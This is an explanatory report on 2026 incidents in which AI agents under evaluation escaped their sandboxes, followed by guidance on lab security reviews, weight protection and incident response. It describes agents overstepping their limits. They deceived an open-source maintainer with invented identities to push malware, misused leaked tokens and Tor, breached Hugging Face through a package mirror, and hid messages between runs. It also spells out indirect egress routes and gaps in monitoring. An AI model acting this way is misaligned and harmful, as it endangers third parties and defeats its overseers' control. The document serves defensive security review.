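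In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the proposal, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

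GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left publicly accessible, and registered accounts with outside network services. It also made a server inside its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held code for exploiting a known flaw in the simulated network, but the setup did not work.

AISI's security team noticed the activity when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

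A proxy that allowed downloads from chosen sites but blocked uploads, account creation and Tor would probably also have stopped most of the 19 actions. It might still have failed, because agents in the July breach escaped by attacking a package mirror that served a similar purpose. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones improved.

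### Preventable errors or a new kind of failure?

Many security practitioners think these incidents mainly reveal poor engineering. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "preventable security mistakes". At the Black Hat conference in August, Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai told Axios that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. A prototype running on his co-founder's home network found the control page of a sound card, looked up its default password on the web and logged in. A badly configured firewall then let it scan systems outside the home network. Antani and Nahum lead security companies, so they have a commercial interest in presenting the problem as one their industry can solve. They are still right that poor engineering left a route to the internet in all five of the Irregular cases.

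The opposing view is that good containment is necessary but will sometimes fail, so the agent's own conduct also matters. Anthropic moved towards this view during its investigation. In July it described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model act as its developers intend). It based this on the models' written statements that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and described the models' conduct as a second failure, alongside the configuration error.

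These incidents give only limited support to the strongest form of this view, that capable agents will defeat controls that would stop ordinary software. Among the incidents with a detailed public account, only the July breach depended on previously unknown flaws. The AISI case was the only one in which deceiving a person was central, and the deception failed. But an agent that finds an open connection has no control to defeat, so the other six cases provide almost no evidence about whether those agents could have broken through a working barrier.

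The six cases are more informative about what the agents were willing to do. A misconfigured firewall around an ordinary test program often harms nobody, because the program was not built to use the resulting connection. Mythos 5 used its connection to look for money, open accounts and publish malware. Anthropic showed each result from that run separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described its surroundings as real in only about 1% of its actions.

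More evidence that the target was real did not stop the model either. In replays started just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, such evidence raised the share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still took the unsanctioned action in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

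The other models responded to different warnings. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. A notice that access was not permitted reduced its rate of action against the site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The internal research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In July, this gave Anthropic some hope that newer models behave better. But in replays from that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

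These experiments also show the limits of simply telling the agent what is out of bounds. A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI's prompt had listed the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, though it did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Labs should therefore give clear instructions, but cannot rely on them to contain an agent over hundreds of steps.

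Anthropic ran these tests on its own models and used other models to score many of the results, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between conditions. Its simulations also suggest that a more capable model is not necessarily more likely to try to cross boundaries. In tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none.

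Training probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible. The company released the version without them because employees found it more usable and its test results were only slightly worse. It now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and likely contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct.

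## What would a security reviewer inspect where a lab runs and stores its models?

A security reviewer examines what an agent, an employee or an intruder could reach if they tried. Better training may make agents less likely to leave the environments a lab puts them in, but the reviewer can't rely on that, because the lab may replace the model within months and good conduct in one test does not guarantee it in the next. Much of the work is testing what the lab believes about its own systems. In all five Irregular cases, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, and a connection test from the right machine would have shown that it did.

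### A threat model with three adversaries

The reviewer starts with the lab's threat model and checks that it covers outsiders, insiders and the lab's own agents.

| Adversary | Starting position | Usual aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Public services, leaked passwords, flaws in common software | Stealing weights, research secrets or customer data; sabotage | A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service |
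| Insiders | A badge, an account and knowledge of where things are | The same, out of greed, grievance or under pressure from someone else | An employee who copies a model |
| The lab's own agents | A running program inside the network, with tools and often credentials | Completing a task or getting a good score | An agent that attacks a package server to fetch a missing file |

A lab can meet a published security benchmark and still have no defence against its own staff. RAND (2024) sets five security levels in its report on the theft of model weights. The threat model for the second level excludes insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

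Agents are the newest addition to what a reviewer would inspect. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from frontier labs. They expect defences against hostile states to stop much of what an agent might try, but the draft contains no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) likewise recommends treating every agent as a privileged insider with firm limits.

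An agent is only partly comparable to an employee. A lab can check a job applicant's background, and the fear of dismissal or prosecution restrains most people, but neither safeguard works on an agent. On the other hand, the lab can record everything an agent does and stop it at any time. The biggest difference is in numbers. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, for example. OpenAI warns that agents can combine permissions and weaknesses that look harmless when a reviewer assesses them separately. The reviewer should therefore assess what a thousand runs could do together.

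Adversaries can also help one another unintentionally. For example, an outsider can plant text in training data or on a web page that changes what an agent does. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening, but they acknowledge that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

### The inspection list

The reviewer can work through the list below in order, which matters a little because traffic records are hard to interpret without knowing which accounts exist.

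| Item | Question | Evidence that would answer it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities and credentials | Who or what can act, and with which rights? | A list of accounts and keys taken from the live systems; attempts to misuse them | Many runs share a key, or a key outlives its run |
| Egress | What can an agent reach, directly or through another service? | Connection tests from every machine the agent can use | The container is closed, but a service behind it is open |
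| Isolation of runs | Can one run leave anything that another can read? | Two test runs that try to pass each other a message | A file name or a stored web page carries the message |
| Software supply chain | Where did each program come from, and who could have swapped it? | An inventory, update dates and signature checks | A trusted name leads to an attacker's file |
| Testing contractors | Do both sides agree on what the test environment can reach? | A written agreement and a joint test before the first run | Each side assumes that the other closed the connection |
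| Safeguards by environment | Which protections run where, and what replaces the missing ones? | A chart of safeguards, checked against live runs | Research runs have fewer safeguards and no stronger walls |
| Model weights | Who can copy them, by what route and how fast? | A list of every copy; a supervised attempt to steal one | Someone finds a copy that was not on the list |

### Identities and credentials

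Ideally, every run has its own credential, which expires when the run ends. Staff can then cut off one run without stopping the others.

A reviewer would compare the list of approved accounts with the accounts that exist on the live system, because an attacker may be able to create new ones. When OpenAI's responders cleaned up the package service on July 20, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. A reviewer would also test the service that issues credentials. In June, agents sent OpenAI's package service a forged administrator credential with an invalid signature, and the service replied with a valid one. On July 9, three days after OpenAI had rebuilt it, the service issued credentials that lasted a year to callers who had not logged in. Those credentials did not give administrator rights, and later attempts to obtain them failed.

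Security practitioners disagree about how much basic security hygiene would help. In *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel held by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Joshua Wright of the firm Counter Hack found no new technique in the July attack. The summary attributes the success of such attacks to familiar weaknesses: flat networks with few internal barriers, old credentials, accounts with too many rights, and unpatched software. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped to run the panel, argues that basic hygiene alone cannot stop autonomous agents. The July record supports both positions. Basic hygiene would have removed the exposed Hugging Face credentials, but no patch existed for the unknown flaws in the package service.

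### Egress through other services

To find indirect routes to the internet, a reviewer can draw a map of every machine and service in the environment, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first can make the second send a request. Any chain of arrows from the agent to the internet is a route out. The route through the package service in the July breach had two arrows, one from the agent to the service and one from the service to the internet.

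Some chains run through services outside the lab. OpenAI describes one in which an agent used a public site for testing web requests to construct a very long address containing a small web page and a program. A public screenshot service opened the address, and its browser ran the program, which fetched data from elsewhere and wrote it onto the page. The service then returned a picture of the page, from which the agent read the data. Each service worked as designed, so a list of forbidden hacking sites would not have helped. A short list of permitted destinations is safer, provided none of them will fetch other addresses on request.

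OpenAI reports that it now lets research clusters connect only to approved destinations. Technical controls block high-risk runs from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, though some of these runs may read stored copies of web pages. Other controls should stop a run, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary. These controls respond to what happened on July 19, when agents created public entry points into OpenAI's cloud.

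These are the company's own statements, and a reviewer would repeat the connection tests to check them. OpenAI notes that several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open an unintended gap, so a test from last quarter is weak evidence about this week's security. The company is building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly. Regular attacks should find more gaps than an annual review, but a model may overlook the same routes as closely related models, so a reviewer would want people or another developer's models to do some of the testing.

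### Isolation between runs

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let a program in one container take over the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker must also break through the software that separates it from the host. The agents that took control of their virtual machines on July 9 showed that this barrier is not sufficient by itself.

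Communication between runs is harder to rule out than direct access. OpenAI found that during training, agents had concealed messages in web addresses that a shared index page stored. Its responders disabled 311 storage areas in the package service that agents had used for messages. A reviewer can test for this by giving one run a random code and asking another to obtain it by any available means. The surest remedy is to give each run its own read-only copy of the services it needs and delete that copy afterwards. This uses more computing power and storage, so the lab may reserve it for runs that test hacking skills.

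### Software that comes from elsewhere

A reviewer would check how the lab would notice a change to any of the thousands of outside software packages its agents and researchers use. Agents planted a substitute for a trusted program in OpenAI's package service by sending a request that the service interpreted in two ways. The service fetched files from a location the agents controlled but saved them under the trusted program's name. Comparing the file's digital fingerprint, at the moment of use, with the one published by the trusted program's maker would have exposed the swap regardless of the file's name.

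A reviewer would check how quickly the lab fixes public flaws, such as the Linux one that agents used on July 19, by comparing the day the fix became available with the day the lab installed it. RAND expects a lab at its third security level to keep an inventory of its software and to secure its entire supply chain, including air conditioners.

### Testing contractors

An outside tester needs access to a model, and sometimes runs it in an environment that the lab has never inspected. RAND's second security level calls for a review of suppliers' security, and its third requires that security to match the lab's own, which a questionnaire cannot establish. The chief executive of Irregular co-wrote RAND's report, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the five cases.

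The most useful evidence would be a short document, signed by the lab and the contractor, that lists what the environment can reach, who monitors it, who may stop a run and who warns anyone harmed. Before the first run, staff from both organisations would try to connect to systems outside the environment from every machine in the exercise. If the contractor holds a copy of the weights, its premises need the same protection as the lab's. Access through an API avoids this because the weights stay with the lab.

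### Safeguards that differ between research and customer products

Labs have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in tests. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would keep the lab from measuring how well the model can hack, which it needs to know before deciding how to protect the released version. OpenAI acknowledges that training and evaluation runs often lack the protections its products have.

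OpenAI's products use a second model to review risky actions. OpenAI later applied this reviewer to some of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The experiment was preliminary, and OpenAI already knew which actions were dangerous. Still, it suggests that a lab can leave some safeguards on without spoiling the test, because a model can review actions that leave the sandbox without interfering with the hacking task inside it.

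### How much protection do several controls give?

Reviewers care whether controls are independent because controls that share a flaw can fail together. Suppose an agent has to get past a sandbox, a network filter and a firewall, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail together once in a million attempts (100 × 100 × 100). If the filter and the firewall run the same software and one flaw opens both, they count as a single barrier, and all three controls fail together once in 10,000 attempts (100 × 100). An escape is then 100 times as likely on each attempt, and the chance of at least one escape over 10,000 attempts rises from about 1% to about 63%.

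Even this calculation is too optimistic for an agent that searches for weaknesses, because it assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. An agent that can work on one barrier at a time and keep its progress needs, on average, 100 tries for each, or about 300 in total instead of a million. Once an agent finds a flaw, that agent and any other that learns of the flaw may be able to exploit it every time until someone fixes it. The agents in the July breach kept their progress by leaving credentials and instructions where later runs could find them.

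For any set of controls, a reviewer should therefore also ask whether an agent keeps its progress when a run ends and whether a failed attack stops the run. If every run starts from scratch and a failed attack ends it, the odds move back towards one in a million.

To test whether controls are independent, the reviewer can list what each pair shares, such as a supplier, an administrator account, a machine or a piece of software. RAND asks for two independent layers at its third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. NIST, whose guidance they build on, warns that variety also adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings.

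### Protecting the weights

A lab can repair its network after a break-in, but it can't recall a stolen model or restore the safeguards that a thief removes. For this reason, RAND treated the security of model weights as a separate problem in 2024. It interviewed 32 experts and described five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers |
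|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Least privilege, a second login factor, access logs | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a managed system, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, with approval from several people | 2 |
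| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights during use where available | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material | 8 |

RAND offered these levels as a guide, not as a standard that a lab could pass. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels therefore rest on the experts' considered judgment, and nobody has shown by experiment that their measures stop the attackers listed in their rows.

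A reviewer inspecting how a lab protects its weights would start with a list of every copy, because one badly protected copy defeats the protection around the rest. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to increasingly confine them to data centres. Making a complete list is hard, even when a lab is responding to a breach. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had locked down the weights of the research models behind the July breach, but on July 29 it shut down another little-used checkpoint from the same family.

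A reviewer would also check how fast a copy of the weights could leave. Weights are much larger than a model's answers, so a lab can put a physical limit on the outgoing connection that slows theft but still lets answers through. For example, copying a 2-terabyte model over a connection that carries 1 megabyte a second would take about 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. The same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of English a second. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a limit as the last defence, for when every other control has failed, and note that it works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. RAND's experts argued heatedly over it. Some called it very useful and cheap, and others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

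A limit of this kind does little to stop an agent from attacking another company, because such an attack needs very little bandwidth. It also does not protect the know-how behind the training, which a person can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

### Later work on the fifth level

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to reach it.

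Thiergart and colleagues turn the idea into draft requirements. They assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They intend SL5 mainly for a lab close to automating its own AI research. The weights must sit in enclaves, which are closed zones inside a network with no outside connection. Only tested and signed programs may run there. Two authorised people must be present in the most sensitive rooms at all times. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without a government's help.

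RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic and concludes that a lab could build an SL5 facility today with proven technology. This conflicts less with the 2024 judgement than it may seem to, because the proposed buildings would run finished models for users such as emergency services, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. Nobody could do ordinary AI research under those conditions.

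### What the labs have claimed

In public statements, labs describe their security using their own levels and measures, so outsiders cannot easily place them on RAND's scale. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced that it had put its ASL-3 security standard into effect. It described more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing bandwidth, and judged for itself that it had met the standard. ASL-3 is easily confused with RAND's SL3, but it excluded threats from employees with lasting access to systems that process weights, whereas SL3 covers insiders.

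OpenAI's 2026 claims mostly concern repairs. After moving the checkpoints from the July breach into restricted storage, the company began replacing the keys that protect them. It asked its outside advisers to validate its main findings and help plan the changes. Its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board reviewed the repairs. Such reviews can improve a plan, but they are a weaker check than having an outside team try to steal the weights. Starting at SL3, RAND recommends well-funded attacks by an elite external team. At SL4, it also recommends repeated attempts to extract the weights.

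No lab appears to claim SL5. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to Thiergart and colleagues' draft, but they and their employers don't necessarily endorse it. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

### The cost of strict isolation to research

A researcher investigating why a model gives an odd answer might open a session on a machine that holds the weights and try 20 small changes in an afternoon. Thiergart and colleagues would forbid such sessions inside an enclave and require every program to be tested and signed before it runs, which could turn an afternoon's work into days.

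Large training runs would also be harder. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and anything too large for the limited connection has to travel between buildings on encrypted disks. Training one model across several sites involves exchanging far too much data for that. The draft mentions a speculative workaround in which sites train separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. RAND's experts had a similar dispute about how many staff should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

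To allow fast experiments, the draft lets programs written by an AI model run without full human review, provided that they stay in confined machines outside the enclaves. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights. An agent that broke out of such a machine would still have no internet connection, but it might be able to read or alter other researchers' experiments.

Restricting internet access can also make evaluations less accurate, because a model without the ability to download tools that AISI's agents had may perform worse than it would in a real attacker's hands. Storing copies of the packages and web pages a task needs can partly make up for this. OpenAI's plan includes such copies and sets stricter limits for riskier work, so low-risk research can still get live web access case by case. A reviewer would check how the lab classifies work by risk, because the May 8 attempt to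 get out through the package service came from a spreadsheet task, which few people would have classed as high risk.

### What certificates and NIST's work add

Many technology companies show their customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 examination covers security, and a company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match them and reviews the results regularly.

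Both give useful evidence about routine matters, such as whether former employees lose their access and whether someone approves changes to important systems. But the company largely decides which systems the auditor examines, so a certificate for its customer product may not cover its research clusters. Neither scheme specifies which attackers the controls should withstand, or specifically requires the auditor to test whether an agent can get out through a package service or pass messages to other runs. A lab could hold both documents and still have every weakness that OpenAI's agents exploited in July. RAND's upper levels refer instead to stricter government schemes, including FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data.

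A standard also needs someone to enforce it. In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND identified four elements of a working system: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and means of enforcement. SOC 2 and ISO 27001 supply requirements and checks, but a lab that doesn't meet them mainly risks losing customers, unless a law or contract imposes other penalties.

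NIST has started to adapt its general guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays that add to or adjust its main catalogue of security controls for particular uses, including single agents, groups of agents and the development of AI models. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. These documents give reviewers and labs a shared list of controls that includes AI-specific ones. The guidance is voluntary for companies and does not come with a certificate.

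Data centres have had less attention. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in stages. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the European standards body ETSI has published requirements for the computing platforms that host AI, which cover part of what such a standard would. The agenda of a July workshop held by NIST (2026) included talks on a government framework for a data-centre standard, the SL5 overlay and an SL3 standard from RAND. A finished SL3 standard would let an auditor check a lab's defences against a stated class of attacker, including the lab's own employees.

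## How would a reviewer judge a lab's detection and response?

Firewalls and separate credentials slow an agent down, and a reviewer also has to find out how the lab's staff use that extra time. The easiest way to start is to measure how long each step of the response to a past incident took. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful activity to the first alarm, and time to stop runs from that alarm until the activity ends. Time to attribute is how long it takes to establish who or what was responsible. Time to notify is how long the people affected wait to be told.

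### The July breach by the clock

OpenAI published timestamps for most of the July breach, so anyone can calculate these intervals. The times below are in UTC.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two alerts about ExploitGym runs | June 27: port-scan alert | July 19, 12:03: alert about unusual account activity | About 22 days |
| Time to detect | July 8, 00:06: agents regain internet access | July 19, 12:03: the same alert | About 11.5 days |
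| Time to stop | July 19, 12:03: the same alert | July 19, 17:37: staff begin stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Time to attribute | July 16: Hugging Face discloses the breach | July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to it | About 4 days |
| Time to notify | July 11, 04:38: a Hugging Face server first gives up credentials | July 20: OpenAI tells Hugging Face | About 9 days |

Each result depends on the starting date. Counting from around May 26, when an internal team noticed forbidden internet access, OpenAI took nearly eight weeks. During the 22 days, another alert on July 5 led OpenAI to rebuild the package mirror. A lab that reports a single "time to detect" can pick the most flattering starting point, so a reviewer should ask for the timestamps.

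Most of the known damage to OpenAI's own cluster happened between the July 19 alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. Agents were reading the company's stored passwords and keys at 14:43, took over the mirror's host machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. A pause within an hour of the alert would have come before all three. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert, which fired at 5:03 on a Sunday morning at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by July 20 but did not end all training and use of the main model until July 25.

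A lab can be slow to notify those affected even after it knows what happened. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government 30 days after that, on September 10. The authorities said the agent had not accessed any individual's personal data. Better monitoring could have led OpenAI to discover the access sooner, but how long it then took to tell the government was largely within its control.

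### Alerts that staff dismiss

An alert fired on June 27, but OpenAI's on-call staff let the run continue. After agents regained internet access on July 8, OpenAI reports no alert until July 19. Better sensors could have produced an alert sooner in July, but the June failure was the staff's decision after the alert fired.

Adding sensors can make reviewers more likely to dismiss alerts. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 1,000 will produce about 20 false alarms in an experiment with 20,000 runs, and someone who has cleared 19 of them may not look hard at the next alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with flawed training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept the flawed tasks in training for longer.

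Hacking tests make unauthorised activity harder to identify because scanning and break-ins are part of the assignment. Staff need a rule that separates an attack on the test's target from an attack on the surrounding network. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance for scanning, credential use and attempts to bypass controls, each with an action to isolate the agent.

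Jake Williams, a practitioner quoted by IANS, calls OpenAI's failure to add monitoring after the mirror was compromised "nothing short of negligence". He is right that responders knew by July 5 that agents had taken over the mirror, and that cyber evaluations resumed two days later without chain-of-thought monitoring. Whether that was negligent depends on what the people who approved the restart knew.

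### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it, but it shut the agents out within about 58 hours of the first leak from its server. In its July 16 disclosure, the company credits a system that uses language models to sort through security data, and says that correlating several signals revealed the attack. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several security layers produced signals during the attack, but their severity stayed too low and nobody put them together in time. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late.

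About two thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions took place on the weekend of July 11 and 12. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not reliably happen before.

To contain the attack, the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, reports that it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left test code everywhere, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

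The responders also had to work out what the agents had taken. They gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face says that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days.

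The refusals could have had serious consequences, because responders can't revoke a stolen credential they don't know about. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the team recovered after decoding the agents' traffic.

Providers have a reason to make their filters strict, because they see only the text of a request and a criminal can claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security argues that the real gap is the lack of a verified route for legitimate responders. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme after the breach, too late for the first analysis. Lee thinks an exception process is not enough and that security teams should test an open-weight model before they need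 one. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which he co-wrote, recommends the same.

A lab can run its own models without these filters, as OpenAI did in the evaluation that caused the breach, but the victims of such a breach cannot. A reviewer should therefore ask how quickly the lab could give a verified victim access to a model that will analyse the attack.

### Can someone stop a run at three in the morning?

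A reviewer can run a drill to see how a lab responds in practice, since a written response plan shows only what should happen. For example, at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a harmless test program in a research cluster could start to copy what OpenAI's agents did in June, scanning neighbouring machines and leaving a note for another run. The reviewer would time how long the lab takes to detect the program and respond.

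A reviewer should first measure how long a person takes to respond to an alert, and check whether the system calls someone else if the first person sleeps through it. Whoever responds then needs written severity levels with specific actions for each. If the plan's only instruction is to "assess the situation", two engineers may reach opposite decisions about the same alert.

She also needs the authority to stop the run without asking the researcher who owns it. The downsides of stopping, lost computing time and an annoyed colleague, are immediate and visible, while the harm from continuing is uncertain and may fall on another company. Granting the authority in advance, as stop-work rules do in some other industries, makes it easier to act on a suspicion. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends granting this authority in advance for agents and naming a human owner for each one.

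The drill should test whether the stop works. Since runs can share what they find, it should include stopping every run of the same evaluation. The reviewer would also check whether the program is still running elsewhere under another name.

In a second drill, the reviewer would show the same note to an alignment researcher, who may find it scientifically interesting but not think of it as a security matter. The reviewer would time how long the news takes to get from the researcher to security staff, because at OpenAI, knowledge of the agents' message board never reached the leaders of the July response.

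The drill ends with the restart, which someone should have to approve based on tests of whether the same failure can recur. Before July 7, OpenAI could have tested whether two runs could still exchange a message and whether the rebuilt mirror could still reach an outside address. Agents did both within two days of the restart, so either test, if thorough, might have led OpenAI to delay it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

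Under its August plan, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, someone had to make a case for stopping the run.

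Other parts of the plan were unfinished when OpenAI published it. The company was building a tool to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and a system to end a run automatically if nobody answers the page. It was also writing severity levels that include unauthorised coordination between runs as a trigger, which would cover the notes that agents left in May. A new protocol will specify who may pause work, who tells affected parties and who may approve a restart.

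OpenAI described its monitoring in more detail on October 29. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, an AI reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and tool use and passes anything suspicious to an investigating agent that reconstructs the events. For the most advanced training runs and internal coding work, these checks happen at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. Because a turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

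If each of these three steps takes the full 30 minutes, an agent can act for 90 minutes before anyone pauses it. The attack on Hugging Face averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour on July 11, so 90 minutes would have allowed about 480. Agents posted the first live Hugging Face credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the server disclosed them. OpenAI's targets therefore protect outsiders only if the alarm comes when an agent starts to break out, well before it reaches anyone else's systems.

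Anthropic's August 31 measures depend less on a person being available to respond. The company built a classifier for its internal cyber evaluations to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Time to stop is therefore close to zero for anything the classifier recognises. However, a false alarm also ends the researcher's run, and an attack that the classifier misses continues as before.

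Previously, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample can miss a rare event. The Claude Opus 4.7 agent attacked a real company in four runs, and if Anthropic had sampled one transcript in ten at random, it would have had about a 66% chance of missing all four (0.9⁴).

Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and attached conditions when it resumed them. Testers must verify the network isolation before every evaluation, let the model try to escape under supervision, and use a monitor that ends any run that leaves its permitted scope. Anthropic also stopped its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review at the end of August.

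### Would the new monitoring have caught the July breach?

OpenAI has since tested its August claim of more than a day's warning by replaying the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

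A replay is better evidence than an estimate, but it is unclear when this one starts counting the warning time. OpenAI's log shows an agent reaching an outside website 76.5 hours before agents first got credentials from Hugging Face's server. An alert half an hour after the agent reached that website would have given 76 hours' warning. The figure of "more than 30 hours" suggests that OpenAI counted from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of July 9. If so, agents had been online for nearly two days by then and had already taken control of the application on Modal.

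OpenAI also chose the incident, ran the test and reported the result. Wijk and colleagues did not check the August claim, because OpenAI's remediation was outside their agreed scope and they had not seen its report before publication. A reviewer could run a fairer test by mixing transcripts of incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen with thousands of ordinary runs. The reviewer would need to count false alarms as well as detected incidents, because a monitor that flags almost everything would also pass the replay.

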